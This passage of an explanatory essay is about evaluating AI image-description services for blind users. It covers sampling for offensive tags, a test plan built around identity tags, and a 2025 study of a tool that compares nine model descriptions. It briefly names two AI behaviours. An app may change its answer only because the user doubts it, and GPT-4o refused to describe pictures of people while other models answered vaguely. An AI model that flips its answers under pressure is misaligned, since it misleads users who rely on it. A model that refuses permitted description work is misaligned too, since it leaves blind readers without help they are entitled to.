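To lower the limit to 35 errors a day, or one in ten million, the platform would need a sample of 30 million pictures with no errors. Nobody can check that many by hand, but the platform could have the model score 30 million pictures for "gorilla" without showing the tag to anyone, and have people check only the pictures that would have received it. If there were 2,000 of those, the work would take a few days. Google could use this method to check whether it still needs its block. The reviewers should see only pictures that are public or whose owners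 have agreed.

The method doesn't work for missing tags, because the pictures that should have received "gorilla" and didn't are scattered among the other 29,998,000. To check for missing tags, the platform still needs pictures with known contents.

Uncertainty about which senses of a word are insulting can also be greater than sampling uncertainty. By the same approximation, finding no insulting words in 17,360 COCO captions is compatible with an underlying rate of about three in a set of that size, whereas the uncertainty about word senses allowed for as many as 977.

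### A test plan for a description service

A description service has to measure both errors, on pictures where a person's identity matters and on pictures where it doesn't.

| What the description does | Identity matters in this picture | Identity doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions it correctly | Success | Possible intrusion |
| Gets it wrong | Wrong tag | Wrong tag, for no benefit |
| Leaves it out | Missing tag | Success |

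Combining results from the two kinds of picture can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a test has 200 pictures of wheelchair users, and the wheelchair matters in 40 of them. A system that never mentions wheelchairs makes the right choice in 160 pictures, or 80%, but the wrong choice in all 40 where the wheelchair matters.

The developer shouldn't decide alone which pictures belong in which column. Blind readers could hear the headline or post that goes with each picture and say what they would want to know about the people in it. They would then listen to the description, say what they think the picture shows and ask any questions. The depicted people would mark anything in the description that is false or unwelcome. The test needs both groups, since a blind reader can't tell that "woman" is wrong for Fernandes, and Fernandes may not realise how little a stranger learns from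 "a person speaking at a lectern". If the groups disagree about using a word that is true, the developer should record both views, because an average would hide the conflict that the service has to resolve.

The readers should also describe the person they imagine. Physical descriptions can suggest a gender without naming one, so a description may be accurate in every word and still leave most readers with a false belief about the person's gender. Some of the readers should be people blind from birth, because they may draw different conclusions from words for colour and hair.

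The service needs separate results for each group, but the samples can be small. Suppose it rejects any tag that is wrong for more than 10% of a group. If it tests a tag on 29 people from the group and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the tag meets this limit. If the tag is wrong for one person, the service needs a sample of 46. Each picture must show a different person, because the service would learn little about other non-binary people from 29 pictures of Fernandes.

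Each test should include follow-up questions after the first description. Testers should ask whether the person in the image is a man or a woman, and then whether the app is sure, since an app may change its answer merely because the user doubts it. The service should repeat the whole test when its supplier changes the model.

### Letting readers compare several answers

No test before release will catch every mistake, so a service could also help users judge a description as they hear it. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) describes a tool that saves blind people the work of comparing several apps. The tool collects nine descriptions of a picture, three from each of three models, then summarises where they agree, where they disagree and which details appear in only some of them.

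Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the tool on nine difficult pictures, including a map, a medicine bottle and a blurry photograph. The researchers asked them to point out anything unreliable. Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per picture with a single description, 2.24 with a plain list of all nine answers, and 2.62 with the tool's summaries, which is 4.9 times as many as with a single description. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 with a single description to 3.93 with the summaries. Fourteen of the fifteen preferred seeing several answers to seeing one.

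Most of the doubts were justified. Of the 118 claims that participants flagged with the summaries, 91 were false or speculative and 13 were matters of opinion. Another 13 were flagged by mistake. For example, one participant doubted a correct detail about Romania on the map because only some models had mentioned it. With single descriptions, 5 of the 24 flags were mistaken. The real improvement is probably less than 4.9-fold, though, because nine answers contain more errors to find than one does.

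The researchers also tried the tool on pictures of people, but GPT-4o refused to describe them and the other two models gave vague answers, so there was little variation to show. No participant chose to test it on people. The tool might still help with words about identity. If some answers said "man" and others "woman", the reader would learn that the picture is ambiguous. Agreement is less informative, because models can share assumptions. If all nine answers described Fernandes as a woman, the summary would list "woman" under the agreements, which made one participant feel "pretty secure" when using the tool.
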